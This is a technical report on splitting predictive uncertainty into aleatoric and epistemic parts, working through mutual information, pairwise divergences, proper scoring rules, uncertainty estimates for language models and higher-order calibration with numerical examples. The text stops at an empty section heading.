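
The parameter-side form of mutual information gives another way to estimate the ordinary epistemic term. If a user picks a model at random and lets it write a whole text, that text is a draw from the mixture. Bayes' rule then gives the models' weights after the text, and the fall in the entropy of those weights, averaged over many such texts, estimates this term. For the two models that write only "a" or only "b", a single text gives the exact answer. The method needs random draws, but translation systems usually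 search for the most probable text and combine their models token by token.

One of the experiments shows why Malinin and Gales wanted a separate epistemic measure. They gave German sentences to an English-to-German translation ensemble, which often copied them to the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore usually lower for these sentences than for ordinary English ones. Using it to detect the German sentences gave an area under the ROC curve of 35 to 41 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. The token-level approximation to mutual information reached 76 per cent, and the best version of reverse mutual information reached 89 per cent.

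### Substitutes for the posterior in large language models

Training a large language model several times is usually too expensive, and the training data are rarely public. Researchers therefore replace the posterior over parameters with something easier to vary. Many also group the generated answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. This turns the problem back into classification, and it can lower the epistemic term but never raise it. If one of two equally weighted models always gives the first wording and the other always gives the second, the epistemic uncertainty is ln 2 over texts and zero over meanings.

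*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarified versions of a question and combines the model's answers to them. Suppose someone asks who won the cup, without specifying the men's or the women's competition. If the model is certain of a different winner in each case, the two answer distributions have an average KL divergence of ln 2 from their mixture. The calculation is the same as for an ensemble, but here the disagreement measures aleatoric uncertainty, because it comes from the ambiguity of the question and not from differences in parameters. The user can remove this uncertainty by saying which competition she meant, but more training data would not reduce it.

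Another approach keeps one model and approximates how its prediction would change with its parameters. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) assumes that all parameters vary independently and with the same variance. The variance of a predicted probability is then approximately proportional to the squared length of its gradient, the list of its rates of change with each parameter. For a text, the paper uses the average of the token probabilities, so the calculation needs only one forward and one backward pass. It omits the common parameter variance, which is unknown. The resulting score can rank answers, but it is not in nats and cannot be compared with a penalty for abstaining.

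Grünefeld and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that estimating the variances from the wrong data is worse. In a test with a small text classifier, their method ranked inputs almost as the full training data did, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Estimates from a single topic had correlations between 0.920 and 0.962. It was harder to predict which of a large language model's answers were correct. Their combined score had the highest average on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, but this was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the score was close to chance.

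Most other methods sample several answers to the same question from one model and measure how much they vary. *Position* argues that these methods measure consistency rather than correctness, so they miss wrong answers that a model gives every time.

### Questions with several right answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether such scores still work when a question has more than one right answer. The question of which hormone is lacking in type 1 diabetes has one right answer, insulin, but several medicines treat type 2 diabetes, so even a perfect model would give varied answers when asked to name one.

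MAQA* and AmbigQA* contain 468 and 2,553 questions from two existing datasets. For each question, they include an estimate of the true answer distribution p*, based on how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the key words of the question. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The true epistemic error of a prediction p is KL(p*‖p), the extra expected log loss from predicting p instead of p*.

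One study estimated mutual information by treating three language models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, as draws from a posterior. It also tested semantic entropy, which is the entropy of one model's answers after grouping them by meaning, and a method that adds misleading information to the prompt and measures how well the answer withstands it. The concordance score is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by true epistemic error, so random ranking would score 0.5.

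| Dataset | Mutual information, three models | Semantic entropy, one model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one right answer) | 0.85–0.87 | 0.73–0.91 |
| MAQA* | 0.50–0.51 | 0.52–0.59 |
| AmbigQA* | 0.58–0.60 | 0.57–0.67 |

The ranges cover both base and instruction-tuned language models. The method with misleading prompts scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on MAQA*, and linear models and small networks trained to predict the epistemic error from the language models' internal activations scored at most 0.65. Most methods did worse as the true answers became more varied, and many ranked the errors in the wrong order for the most ambiguous questions.

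Tomov and colleagues explain the good results on TriviaQA with a proof. When only one answer is right, the epistemic error is −ln p(y*), where y* is that answer. A prediction with high entropy cannot give any answer, including the right one, a high probability, so its error must be large. Mutual information is never greater than the mixture's entropy, so high mutual information also implies a large error. A low value gives only a probabilistic guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong, but this is rare if its average loss is low.

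Mutual information stops being a reliable guide to the divergence from p* when p* can be spread over several answers. Suppose three models are each certain of a different component of the fire triangle. Their mutual information is at its maximum, ln 3 = 1.099, but their mixture gives each component probability 1/3, and its divergence from p* is only 0.006. If instead all three models give "heat" a probability of 0.98 and the other two components 0.01 each, their mutual information is zero and the divergence is 1.897. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that no function of a single prediction can reveal its epistemic error, since the same prediction could be exactly right or have an error of at least ln K.

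These examples violate the assumption that one of the models is right, so they do not contradict the identity. In the first example, none of the three models predicts p*, and only their average is close to it. The experiment therefore tested whether three separately developed language models were a useful substitute for a posterior, and on ambiguous questions they were not.

The estimate of p* is also open to question. Tomov and colleagues got similar distributions from other collections of text, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach such frequencies with unlimited data. How often Wikipedia mentions an answer also does not measure how good the answer is. For example, a model that always answers "heat" is never wrong about the fire triangle, but it has a large divergence from p*.

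*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates two kinds of ambiguity that affect uncertainty scores in opposite ways. When a question has many valid answers, a good model varies its answers and so seems more uncertain than it should. When the question is unclear, models tend to pick one interpretation and answer confidently, so the scores are lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. A user therefore cannot tell from a low score whether the model can answer the question correctly or has guessed what it means.

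## Changing the prediction, the direction of the divergence or the loss

The epistemic term is 0.289 when the forecaster announces the mixture, the labels come from one of the plausible models, and the loss is log loss. Researchers have changed each of these choices, and most rival measures of uncertainty come from one such change.

### Deploying a single model

Many users deploy one network instead of computing the mixture. Their expected regret is the epistemic term plus KL(p̄‖q), where q is that network's prediction.

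| Deployed prediction | Epistemic term | KL(p̄‖q) | Expected regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture (0.6) | 0.289 | 0 | 0.289 | 0.673 |
| First model (0.9) | 0.289 | 0.311 | 0.601 | 0.984 |
| Second model (0.8) | 0.289 | 0.105 | 0.394 | 0.778 |
| Third model (0.1) | 0.289 | 0.751 | 1.040 | 1.424 |
| One of the three at random | 0.289 | 0.389 | 0.678 | 1.062 |

The mutual information is the same in every row, but a user of the third model should expect more than three times that regret. In their paper on adversarial models, Schweighofer and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of one chosen model is a separate problem. Their example is an epidemic whose infection rate is uncertain. Before choosing a rate, a forecaster can ask whether all the rates that fit the early data lead to similar predictions. After choosing one, she needs to know whether the other plausible rates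 lead to predictions similar to hers. This second question matters more as more people rely on models that somebody else trained.

### What averaging saves

The 0.389 in the last row is the reverse mutual information, the average of KL(p̄‖p_θ) over the three models. Malinin and Gales introduced it because they could estimate it using only texts generated by the mixture. It is also how much lower the forecaster expects her loss to be if she announces the mixture instead of the prediction of a randomly chosen model. Before she sees the label, she gives "cat" the mixture's probability, 0.6, so she expects a loss of 0.673 from the mixture and 1.062 from a randomly chosen model.

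Mutual information is the difference between the mixture's expected loss, 0.673, and the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the right model, 0.384. Reverse mutual information is the difference between 0.673 and the third expected loss, 1.062.

Averaging the models' predictions reduces the loss even if none of the models is right. The mixture's loss is below the models' average loss by 0.366 if the animal is a cat and by 0.423 if it is a dog, so the average reduction is between these two numbers whatever the true share of cats. If only 30 per cent of such photographs showed cats, it would be 0.406. Reverse mutual information instead weights the two reductions by the mixture's own probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) derives the general result from Jensen's inequality, since log loss is a convex (upward-curving) function of the predicted probability.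 Labelled test data is enough to measure the reduction directly, whereas measuring the regret requires the true label distribution.

A bad ensemble can have a large saving, because the ensemble's loss is the average loss of its members minus the saving, and a bad member raises both the average loss and the saving. If the third model gave "cat" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the reverse mutual information would rise from 0.389 to 1.248, but the mixture's expected loss would rise slightly too, from 0.673 to 0.684. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) uses the saving as both a measure of diversity and a training target. Rewarding diversity during training had opposite effects on ensembles of large and small networks.

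### Comparing every pair of models

The regret of a randomly chosen model, 0.678, is also the expected pairwise KL divergence, the average of KL(p_θ‖p_θ') when both θ and θ' are independent draws from the posterior. To see this, let q in the regret formula be p_θ' and average over θ':

E_θ,θ'[KL(p_θ‖p_θ')] = E_θ[KL(p_θ‖p̄)] + E_θ'[KL(p̄‖p_θ')]

The right side is mutual information plus reverse mutual information. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* traces the pairwise measure to Malinin's work in 2019.

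Unlike mutual information, the reverse and pairwise measures have no upper limit. The next table changes only the third model.

| Third model's probability of "cat" | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information | Expected pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.389 | 0.678 |
| 0.001 | 0.406 | 1.248 | 1.655 |
| 0 | 0.409 | infinite | infinite |

When the third model gives "cat" zero probability, its loss is infinite as soon as a cat appears. The mixture still gives "cat" a probability of 0.567, so its regret stays finite. A pairwise score can therefore depend mainly on how close one member's smallest probability is to zero, and finite data rarely determine that probability well.

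Gillis and Trappenberg also describe a bounded version, which replaces each pair's KL divergence with its Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is at most ln 2. In the original example, it averages 0.218 over the three pairs. A pair's Jensen–Shannon divergence is the regret that would remain if someone had narrowed the choice to those two models.

Software often reports a different pairwise number from the 0.678 above. The formula in Gillis and colleagues averages over the M(M − 1) ordered pairs of different models, while the identity averages over all M² pairs, including each model paired with itself. For three models, leaving out the self-pairs multiplies the result by 3/2, which gives 1.018. This larger number is an unbiased estimate of the pairwise divergence under the posterior that the models came from, because two different models are independent draws, while the smaller number describes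 the three models themselves. Subtracting the mutual information from the larger number therefore doesn't give the reverse mutual information.

The sum also avoids comparing every pair of models, which takes a number of comparisons quadratic in M. Comparing each of the M models with the mixture once is enough to compute both the mutual information and the reverse mutual information. Multiplying their sum by M/(M − 1) gives the unbiased estimate.

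### The case for pairwise divergence

Schweighofer and colleagues proposed the pairwise divergence in 2023 as a replacement for mutual information. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should measure the mismatch between a model and the truth, and that KL(p_θ‖p̄) uses the mixture in place of the truth, even though the mixture may not match any plausible model. For example, none of the three models predicts the mixture's 0.6, so if one of them is right, 0.6 is wrong. Since any model could be the true one, they compare each model with every candidate and weight the candidates by the posterior. In their view, the reverse mutual information is what the standard measure leaves out.

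They also dispute Malinin and Gales's claim that only mutual information splits cleanly from a total. The average cross-entropy between two randomly drawn models is a total that splits into the usual aleatoric term plus the pairwise divergence. In the example, it is 1.062, the sum of 0.384 and 0.678.

The objection to the mixture applies only if the second argument of the divergence represents the truth. In the derivation from log loss, the first argument, p_θ, is the truth, and the second, p̄, is only what the forecaster announces. The proof does not require 0.6 to be right, and 0.289 is her expected regret for announcing a number that she knows none of the models predicts.

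In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) reach the same measure without that reading. They keep log loss but let the learner predict by drawing a model at random from its posterior. They consider this more faithful to the learner's beliefs, because a learner that always predicts the average does not behave as it believes. In the example, drawing at random gives an expected log loss 0.389 higher than averaging, so a forecaster who can average the models has no reason to do it. The pairwise measure suits someone who will deploy a single network but has not yet chosen which one.

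### Nine measures from one cross-entropy

In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer and colleagues treat all these measures as approximations of one quantity:

CE(predicting model, true model) = H(predicting model) + KL(predicting model‖true model)

The true model is unknown, so the measures use a substitute: one reference model, the mixture, or every model weighted by the posterior. The predicting model can be one given model, the mixture, or a random draw from the posterior. These choices combine to give nine measures. In the table, the first model is the given model and the second is the reference. Each cell shows the total, followed by the aleatoric and epistemic parts.

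| Predicting model | Truth: second model | Truth: mixture | Truth: every model, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.362 = 0.325 + 0.037 | 0.551 = 0.325 + 0.226 | 0.923 = 0.325 + 0.598 |
| Mixture | 0.778 = 0.673 + 0.105 | 0.673 = 0.673 + 0 | 1.062 = 0.673 + 0.389 |
| Random model | 0.778 = 0.384 + 0.394 | 0.673 = 0.384 + 0.289 | 1.062 = 0.384 + 0.678 |

The standard measure is in the middle of the bottom row. The right column contains, from bottom to top, the pairwise divergence, the reverse mutual information and the measure from the paper on adversarial models. The left column suits cases where one model serves as a benchmark for another, as in speculative decoding, where a small language model drafts text and a larger one checks it.

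The totals in the last two rows are equal because cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, but the split is different. When the mixture predicts, its entire entropy of 0.673 counts as aleatoric, although 0.289 of it comes from not knowing which model is right. In this framework, the aleatoric part is the randomness of whatever model makes the prediction, which may not resemble the randomness in the world.

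Log loss puts the arguments in the opposite order. In this report's notation, the expected loss of deploying a model is CE(true model, predicting model), because the true model generates the labels. Schweighofer and colleagues considered this order and rejected it because a user can't predict with the true model and so has little use for a measure of that model's randomness.

For a random model, the two orders give the same pairwise average, but for one given model they can differ greatly. Suppose the deployed model gives "cat" probability 1 and all the other plausible models give it 0.9. If the other models are taken as the truth, the framework's total is 0.105, but the user's expected log loss is infinite because one animal in ten is a dog. If instead the deployed model gives "cat" 0.9 and the others give it 1, the framework's total is infinite and the expected log loss is 0.105. A user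 whose predictions are scored by log loss should therefore use the order that log loss gives. Experiments would be needed to tell whether the framework's order ranks inputs better in practice.

### Other losses split in the same way

The derivation of the identity needs very little from log loss. For any loss, write L(p, q) for the expected loss of announcing q when labels come from p. Then define

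entropy: H_L(p) = L(p, p)

divergence: D_L(p‖q) = L(p, q) − H_L(p)

The loss is a proper scoring rule if this divergence is never negative, so that nobody can lower her expected loss by announcing something other than her belief. Since L(p, q) is an average over labels drawn from p, it is linear in p, and the earlier steps carry over:

H_L(p̄) = E_θ[H_L(p_θ)] + E_θ[D_L(p_θ‖p̄)]

The formula for the regret of any other announcement also holds, so the pairwise divergence is always the sum of the forward and reverse divergences, as *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) notes.

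For strictly proper rules, the divergence is a Bregman divergence. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) builds each rule from a convex function G, the negative of the entropy. The divergence D_L(p‖q) is how far G lies above its tangent at q, measured at p. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) also states the converse, that a differentiable scoring rule is strictly proper if its regret is a Bregman divergence.

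Three other losses are common:

- Brier loss is the sum over labels of the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. Its entropy is 1 − Σ p(y)², the chance that two independent draws from p have different labels.
- Spherical loss is 1 minus q(y) divided by the length of q, the square root of Σ q(k)².
- 0/1 loss is 1 if the most probable label in q is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its entropy is 1 minus the largest probability in p.

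The next table applies all four losses to the photograph. Its last three columns change the prediction or the direction of the divergence.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Regret of the first model | Reverse divergence | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.673 | 0.384 | 0.289 | 0.601 | 0.389 | 0.678 |
| Brier | 0.480 | 0.227 | 0.253 | 0.433 | 0.253 | 0.507 |
| Spherical | 0.279 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.238 | 0.127 | 0.284 |
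| 0/1 | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.333 |

The losses have different scales, so the total of 0.480 under Brier loss can't be meaningfully compared with the total of 0.673 under log loss. The epistemic share of each total can be compared. It is 43 per cent under log loss, 53 per cent under Brier loss and 67 per cent under 0/1 loss, so whether the doubt about this photograph is mostly epistemic depends on the loss.

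Under Brier loss, the forward and reverse divergences are equal because squared distance is symmetric. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* points out that the reduction in loss from averaging then equals the variance of the ensemble's predictions. In the example, this reduction is 0.253 whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

Under 0/1 loss, deploying the first model adds no regret, because it and the mixture both choose "cat". The whole epistemic term comes from the third model. If that model is right, the mixture's choice is wrong nine times in ten and the best choice is wrong one time in ten, so the regret is 0.8, with weight one third. The loss is proper but not strictly proper, because predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 incur the same loss. Two models that give "cat" 0.55 and 0.95 therefore have no epistemic uncertainty under 0/1 loss, but their mutual information is 0.119. Hofman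 and colleagues describe this as the difference between uncertainty about the best decision and uncertainty about the outcome.

Entropies that do not come from a loss can break the identity. Schweighofer and colleagues extend their framework to Rényi entropies, a family that includes the ordinary entropy, and define each Rényi cross-entropy as an entropy plus a divergence. For the Rényi entropy −ln Σ p(y)², the mixture has an entropy of 0.654, but the models' average entropy plus their average divergence from the mixture is 0.656. The two differ because this cross-entropy is not linear in its first argument, so its average over the models no longer equals its value for the mixture.

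### Squared error and other losses for real-valued outcomes

Under squared error, the forecaster's best single guess for a numerical outcome is the mean of the mixture. The total uncertainty is the variance of the mixture, the aleatoric part is the average variance of the separate predictions, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. In the three-model example, counting "cat" as 1 and "dog" as 0 gives a total of 0.240, of which 0.113 is aleatoric and 0.127 is epistemic. These are half the Brier values.

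Squared error removes the dependence on noise that Fishkov and colleagues objected to. For the river forecasts whose means have a variance of one square metre, the epistemic term is one square metre whatever the noise. But its numerical value depends on the unit, so the same disagreement is 10,000 in square centimetres.

Fishkov and colleagues also use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is the integral of the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Like log loss, it evaluates the whole forecast, but it is measured in the same unit as the outcome. The next table again uses the two models that predict −1 and 1 metres, each with a noise variance of 0.01 square metres.

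| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.190 | −0.884 | 0.693 | nats, with densities per metre |
| Squared error | 1.010 | 0.010 | 1.000 | square metres |
| CRPS | 0.528 | 0.056 | 0.472 | metres |

If the models moved to −10 and 10 metres, the epistemic term would stay at ln 2 under log loss, because the two predictions already barely overlap. It would rise to 100 square metres under squared error and to about 5 metres under CRPS. A flood planner for whom an error of 20 metres is much worse than one of 2 metres would want one of those two losses.

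### One wrong prediction under three losses

Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the effect of the loss with a model that predicts 0.55 for a label whose true probability is 0.9. The first row of the table gives the regret of this prediction, and the other rows use different numbers.

| True probability | Predicted probability | Log regret | Brier regret | 0/1 regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.293 | 0.245 | 0 |
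| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.453 | 0.405 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0362 | 0.0002 | 0 |

A prediction of 0.55 is far from the truth but still leads to the right choice of label, so its 0/1 regret is zero. Moving it to 0.45 changes the choice, and the 0/1 regret jumps to 0.8 while the other two regrets rise moderately. The last two rows show how log loss and Brier loss differ. Brier loss penalizes an error of 0.01 near 0.5 and an error of 0.0099 near zero almost equally, whereas log loss penalizes the second about 180 times as much. Someone pricing insurance against a rare disaster needs log loss or a similar loss, because a probability 100 times too low would ruin her.

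### Matching the measure to the loss

Hofman and colleagues recommend choosing the loss by the task, and they prove this for selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer its most uncertain inputs. They measure the average loss on the remaining inputs, over all rejection rates, which is lowest when the model rejects the inputs with the highest expected loss first. If the model predicts the mixture, its expected loss under its own beliefs is the total uncertainty, computed with the task's loss. Neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part alone gives the right order, so Hofman and colleagues question the common practice of judging epistemic measures on this task.

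With two labels, log, Brier and 0/1 loss all put inputs in the same order of total uncertainty, because the total under each rises as the mixture gets closer to an even chance. With three labels, the order can depend on the loss. A mixture of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an entropy of 0.693 and an error probability of 0.5, while a mixture of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 has an entropy of 1.000 and an error probability of 0.45. A system that uses entropy rejects the second input before the first, although it is more likely to be wrong about the first.

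The proof does not extend to other uses. Hofman and colleagues conclude that no single measure is best for every task. In their experiments, the epistemic term from log loss was best at detecting inputs from an unfamiliar dataset, and the term from 0/1 loss was best for choosing which examples to label. They suggest that a label is most useful when the models disagree about the most likely class, which is exactly when the 0/1 term is positive.

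Kotelevskii and Panov study a different match, between the uncertainty measure and the training loss. They trained ensembles of 20 networks with several scoring rules and measured each ensemble's uncertainty with the same rule or another one. Matching rules gave consistently good results, while mismatched rules sometimes gave poor ones. They recommend matching but don't consider it a strict requirement. They could not train with 0/1 loss because it isn't differentiable.

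The two recommendations conflict in the common case where a network is trained with log loss but its users care only about its error rate. Hofman and colleagues would compute its uncertainty with 0/1 loss, and Kotelevskii and Panov would use log loss. With unlimited data and a model class that contains the true probabilities, the training loss would not matter, because the true probabilities minimize every strictly proper loss in expectation. The choice of loss for computing uncertainty would then depend only on the task. With finite data, networks trained with different losses make different errors, and Hofman and colleagues leave the effect of the training loss to future work.

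## What the epistemic term estimates, and the objections to it

The epistemic term for the photograph is 0.289, but at most one of the three models is right about the photograph's label distribution. The regret the forecaster actually incurs by announcing 0.6 is KL(p*‖p̄), where p* is the real label distribution. The epistemic term is the regret she expects, averaged over the settings she considers plausible. Some objections concern the gap between the expected and actual regret. Others compare the epistemic term with something else, such as how far the model's entropy will fall with more training data, or the model's ignorance.

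### Expected and incurred regret

Under the Beta(1,1) belief, which treats every probability of heads as equally plausible, the forecaster predicts 0.5 and expects a regret of 0.193. Her actual regret is 0.693 − H(p*), which depends on the coin's true probability of heads, p*.

| True probability of heads | Incurred regret |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.368 |
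| 1 or 0 | 0.693 |

She expects a regret of 0.193, but she assigns a 60 per cent probability to coins between 0.2 and 0.8, all of which give a smaller regret. The remaining coins raise the average because their regrets are much larger.

The epistemic term and the incurred regret agree on average if the coin's probability is drawn from her prior, the flips come from that coin, and she updates exactly by Bayes' rule. If the first flip lands heads, she announces 0.667 and her epistemic term is 0.137. The average incurred regret among all coins from the prior whose first flip lands heads is also 0.137. But the regret is 0.059 for a fair coin and 0.405 for a coin that always lands heads.

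In real problems, the truth is rarely drawn from a known prior. With a correct model and plenty of data, the prior matters little, but individual results still vary. After n flips of a coin, the epistemic term is about 1/(2n) and the incurred regret is about z²/(2n), where z is the prediction's error in standard errors. Over many datasets, z² averages 1, so the two agree on average for any fixed coin that can land either way. In a single dataset, the incurred regret is more than twice the epistemic term about 16 per cent of the time and less than half of it about 52 per cent of the time. Checking whether the epistemic term is accurate therefore requires averaging over many inputs or datasets.

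If the model class is wrong, the epistemic term need not match the regret even on average. Suppose the forecaster believes that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.8, but it is really 0.3. After 100 flips with 30 heads, almost all the weight is on 0.5, and the epistemic term is below 10⁻²⁰. Her actual regret is 0.082 and will stay there however often she flips the coin. The epistemic term can also be too large. If 30 per cent of photographs like the one in the example show cats, announcing 0.6 has a regret of 0.184, less than the 0.289 she expected.

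Paplhám and colleagues point out that regret against the real label distribution includes error from a limited model class, imperfect training and limited data. But the epistemic term covers only uncertainty that the posterior represents. Wimmer and colleagues remark that analyses often leave out the possibility that the model class is wrong because it is hard to treat formally.

### Checking the spread against real labels

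Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, replace the assumption that the model is right with a checkable condition. Their example is a classifier that gives a 50 per cent chance that a bone on an X-ray needs a cast. The scans with this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly do not. Either way, half the scans lead to a cast, so the classifier is calibrated in the ordinary sense.

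Higher-order calibration is a stricter condition. It applies to predictors that output a weighted collection of label distributions, as an ensemble does. Among all inputs that receive the same collection, the real label distributions must occur in the predicted proportions. In the three-model example, among the photographs that receive the predictions 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, a third must have a real cat probability of 0.9, a third 0.8 and a third 0.1.

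Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the aleatoric term equals the average real entropy of the inputs in the group, and the epistemic term equals the average KL divergence of their real distributions from the group's mean, which is the group's average incurred regret. The proof assumes nothing about how the data arise, whereas the usual Bayesian guarantee requires a model class that contains the truth, feasible inference and a sample that grows without limit.

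The result holds for groups, not for single inputs. Each photograph in the example still has a regret of 0.226, 0.092 or 0.551, and the predictor's output does not show which, because it is the same for every photograph in the group. Under higher-order calibration, epistemic uncertainty is the average regret from giving the same prediction to inputs that really differ.

One label per input is not enough to check the condition, because ambiguous scans and a mixture of clear ones both produce half casts and half no casts. Two independent labels per input, such as two doctors' opinions, distinguish these cases, because the doctors disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones. In the three-model example, two labels for the same photograph should differ 22.7 per cent of the time if the condition holds. If every photograph in the group had a real cat probability of 0.6, they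 would differ 48 per cent of the time.

The share of differing pairs is also the aleatoric term under Brier loss, so two labels per input are enough to check that term. Log loss requires more labels because entropy is not a quadratic function of the probability. Ahdritz and colleagues show that the number of labels per input needed to estimate the average entropy within ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^1.39, and the calibration must also become much more precise as this number grows.

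Their simplest method starts with an ordinary classifier and groups inputs by its predictions. It collects several labels for each input in a calibration set and turns them into a list of label frequencies. The lists from a group then serve as the prediction for every input in that group. They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs each labelled by at least 50 people, using half for calibration and half for testing. The error of the aleatoric estimate fell as they used more labels per photograph, and using more than two clearly helped.

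The photographs with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty were mostly odd angles and close crops that people recognised easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that people labelled differently. A higher-order predictor can therefore help a user decide whether to improve the model or accept the uncertainty, but only if several labels per input are available. They aren't for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers. The number of labelled examples the method may need also grows as the number of classes raised to the power of the number of labels per input.

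A predictor can have an accurate aleatoric term without being higher-order calibrated. If every photograph has one certain label, a predictor that is always certain of the wrong label has an aleatoric term of zero, which is correct. Its epistemic term is also zero, although its incurred regret is infinite.

### What more data will do to the entropy

People often describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Read this way, 0.289 is a forecast of how far the mixture's entropy will fall if training continues indefinitely. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al.) argues that mutual information is only an estimate of this long-run fall, and often a bad one.

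The argument starts from the entropy that remains after unlimited data. If the data eventually single out one parameter setting θ, the remaining entropy is that of its prediction, H(p_θ). The forecaster does not yet know θ, so her best guess under squared error is the posterior average of H(p_θ), which is the aleatoric term. Subtracting this from the current entropy gives the mutual information, which is her best guess of how much the entropy will fall. It is the best guess only according to her own beliefs, which may be inaccurate.

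The long-run fall in entropy also differs from the incurred regret, although both have the same posterior average. Regret can't be negative, but the fall can be, because entropy can rise with more data if the current prediction is too confident. The next table shows both quantities for a forecaster with a uniform prior who watches a fair coin.

| Flips seen | Mutual information | Information the next flip will give on average | Incurred regret | Long-run fall in entropy |
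|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 | 0 |
| One head | 0.137 | 0.085 | 0.059 | −0.057 |
| Seven heads, three tails | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.059 | −0.057 |

The third column is the expected fall in the entropy of her belief about the coin when the next flip comes from the real, fair coin. Mutual information is the same expected fall, but with the next flip drawn from her own mixture. After one head, that mixture gives heads a probability of two thirds, so mutual information overstates how much she will learn.

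Bickford Smith and colleagues measured both errors in two models simple enough for exact updating. One was a fair coin with a Beta prior, and the other was a Gaussian variable whose mean and variance, both 1, were unknown to the learner. They generated datasets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and averaged the squared errors over 50 random seeds. Mutual information was closer to the true gain from one more observation than to the long-run fall. Both errors shrank as the datasets grew, because the learner's simulated future observations came to resemble the real ones. Since the models were correct and the updating exact, the errors came only from having little data.

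Their paper replaces the usual split with one between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Defining this split requires a loss, a learning method and a rule for gathering data. The rule matters because some data are useless for a particular question. In Young's example, the training data contain no information about a hidden coin. The epistemic term is 0.368, but the entropy will never fall, however many such data arrive. Young connects this 0.368 to the minimum excess risk defined by Xu and Raginsky in 2022, which is the average regret that remains after training. This regret usually vanishes as data accumulate, but here it stays at 0.368. Someone who learned how the hidden coin landed would still lower her expected loss by that amount, so the value is correct as a measure of regret, but it overstates what more training will achieve.

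### Training on more of the data

The errors are larger for neural networks than for the coin. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on 1 to 100 per cent of the available examples from CIFAR-10 (photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They used ten-member deep ensembles and ten draws from a Laplace approximation, and averaged the terms over the test images. The table gives the terms as shares of the maximum possible entropy.

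| Data and method | Aleatoric, 1% of data | Aleatoric, all data | Epistemic, 1% of data | Epistemic, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 0.710 | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 0.636 | 0.046 | 0.214 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, deep ensemble | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, Laplace | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.766 | 0.072 |

If the aleatoric term measured irreducible noise, it would stay the same as the training set grew. Wimmer and colleagues expected the term to start too low and rise to its true value, but it fell in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the Laplace approximation on MNIST, it rose from 0.009 to 0.063 with 5 per cent of the data, then fell to 0.022.

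An exact Bayesian's aleatoric term should move towards the real entropy, which may be higher or lower than her first estimate, so a fall in the term is not in itself a mistake. Under a uniform prior, the aleatoric term for a coin starts at 0.5. After two flips it is 0.458 if they match and 0.583 if they differ. Before flipping, she gives a match probability 2/3, so she expects no change on average. If the coin always lands heads, the term goes to zero. Most photographs of cats and trucks are also unambiguous, so the term should fall for them too.

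The epistemic term's underestimate on CIFAR-10 is harder to excuse. With 1 per cent of the data, about 500 photographs, the ensemble's total uncertainty was 0.943, and the decomposition assigned three quarters of it to noise. A user who took this literally would have stopped collecting data. With all the data, the total fell by 0.824 to 0.119, whereas the epistemic term had forecast a fall of 0.232. The networks trained on 1 per cent of the data had learned too little to make sharp predictions and were vague in similar ways, so the aleatoric term included uncertainty that more data could remove. Here the total uncertainty was a better forecast of the fall than the epistemic term.

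### Why mutual information still chooses useful labels

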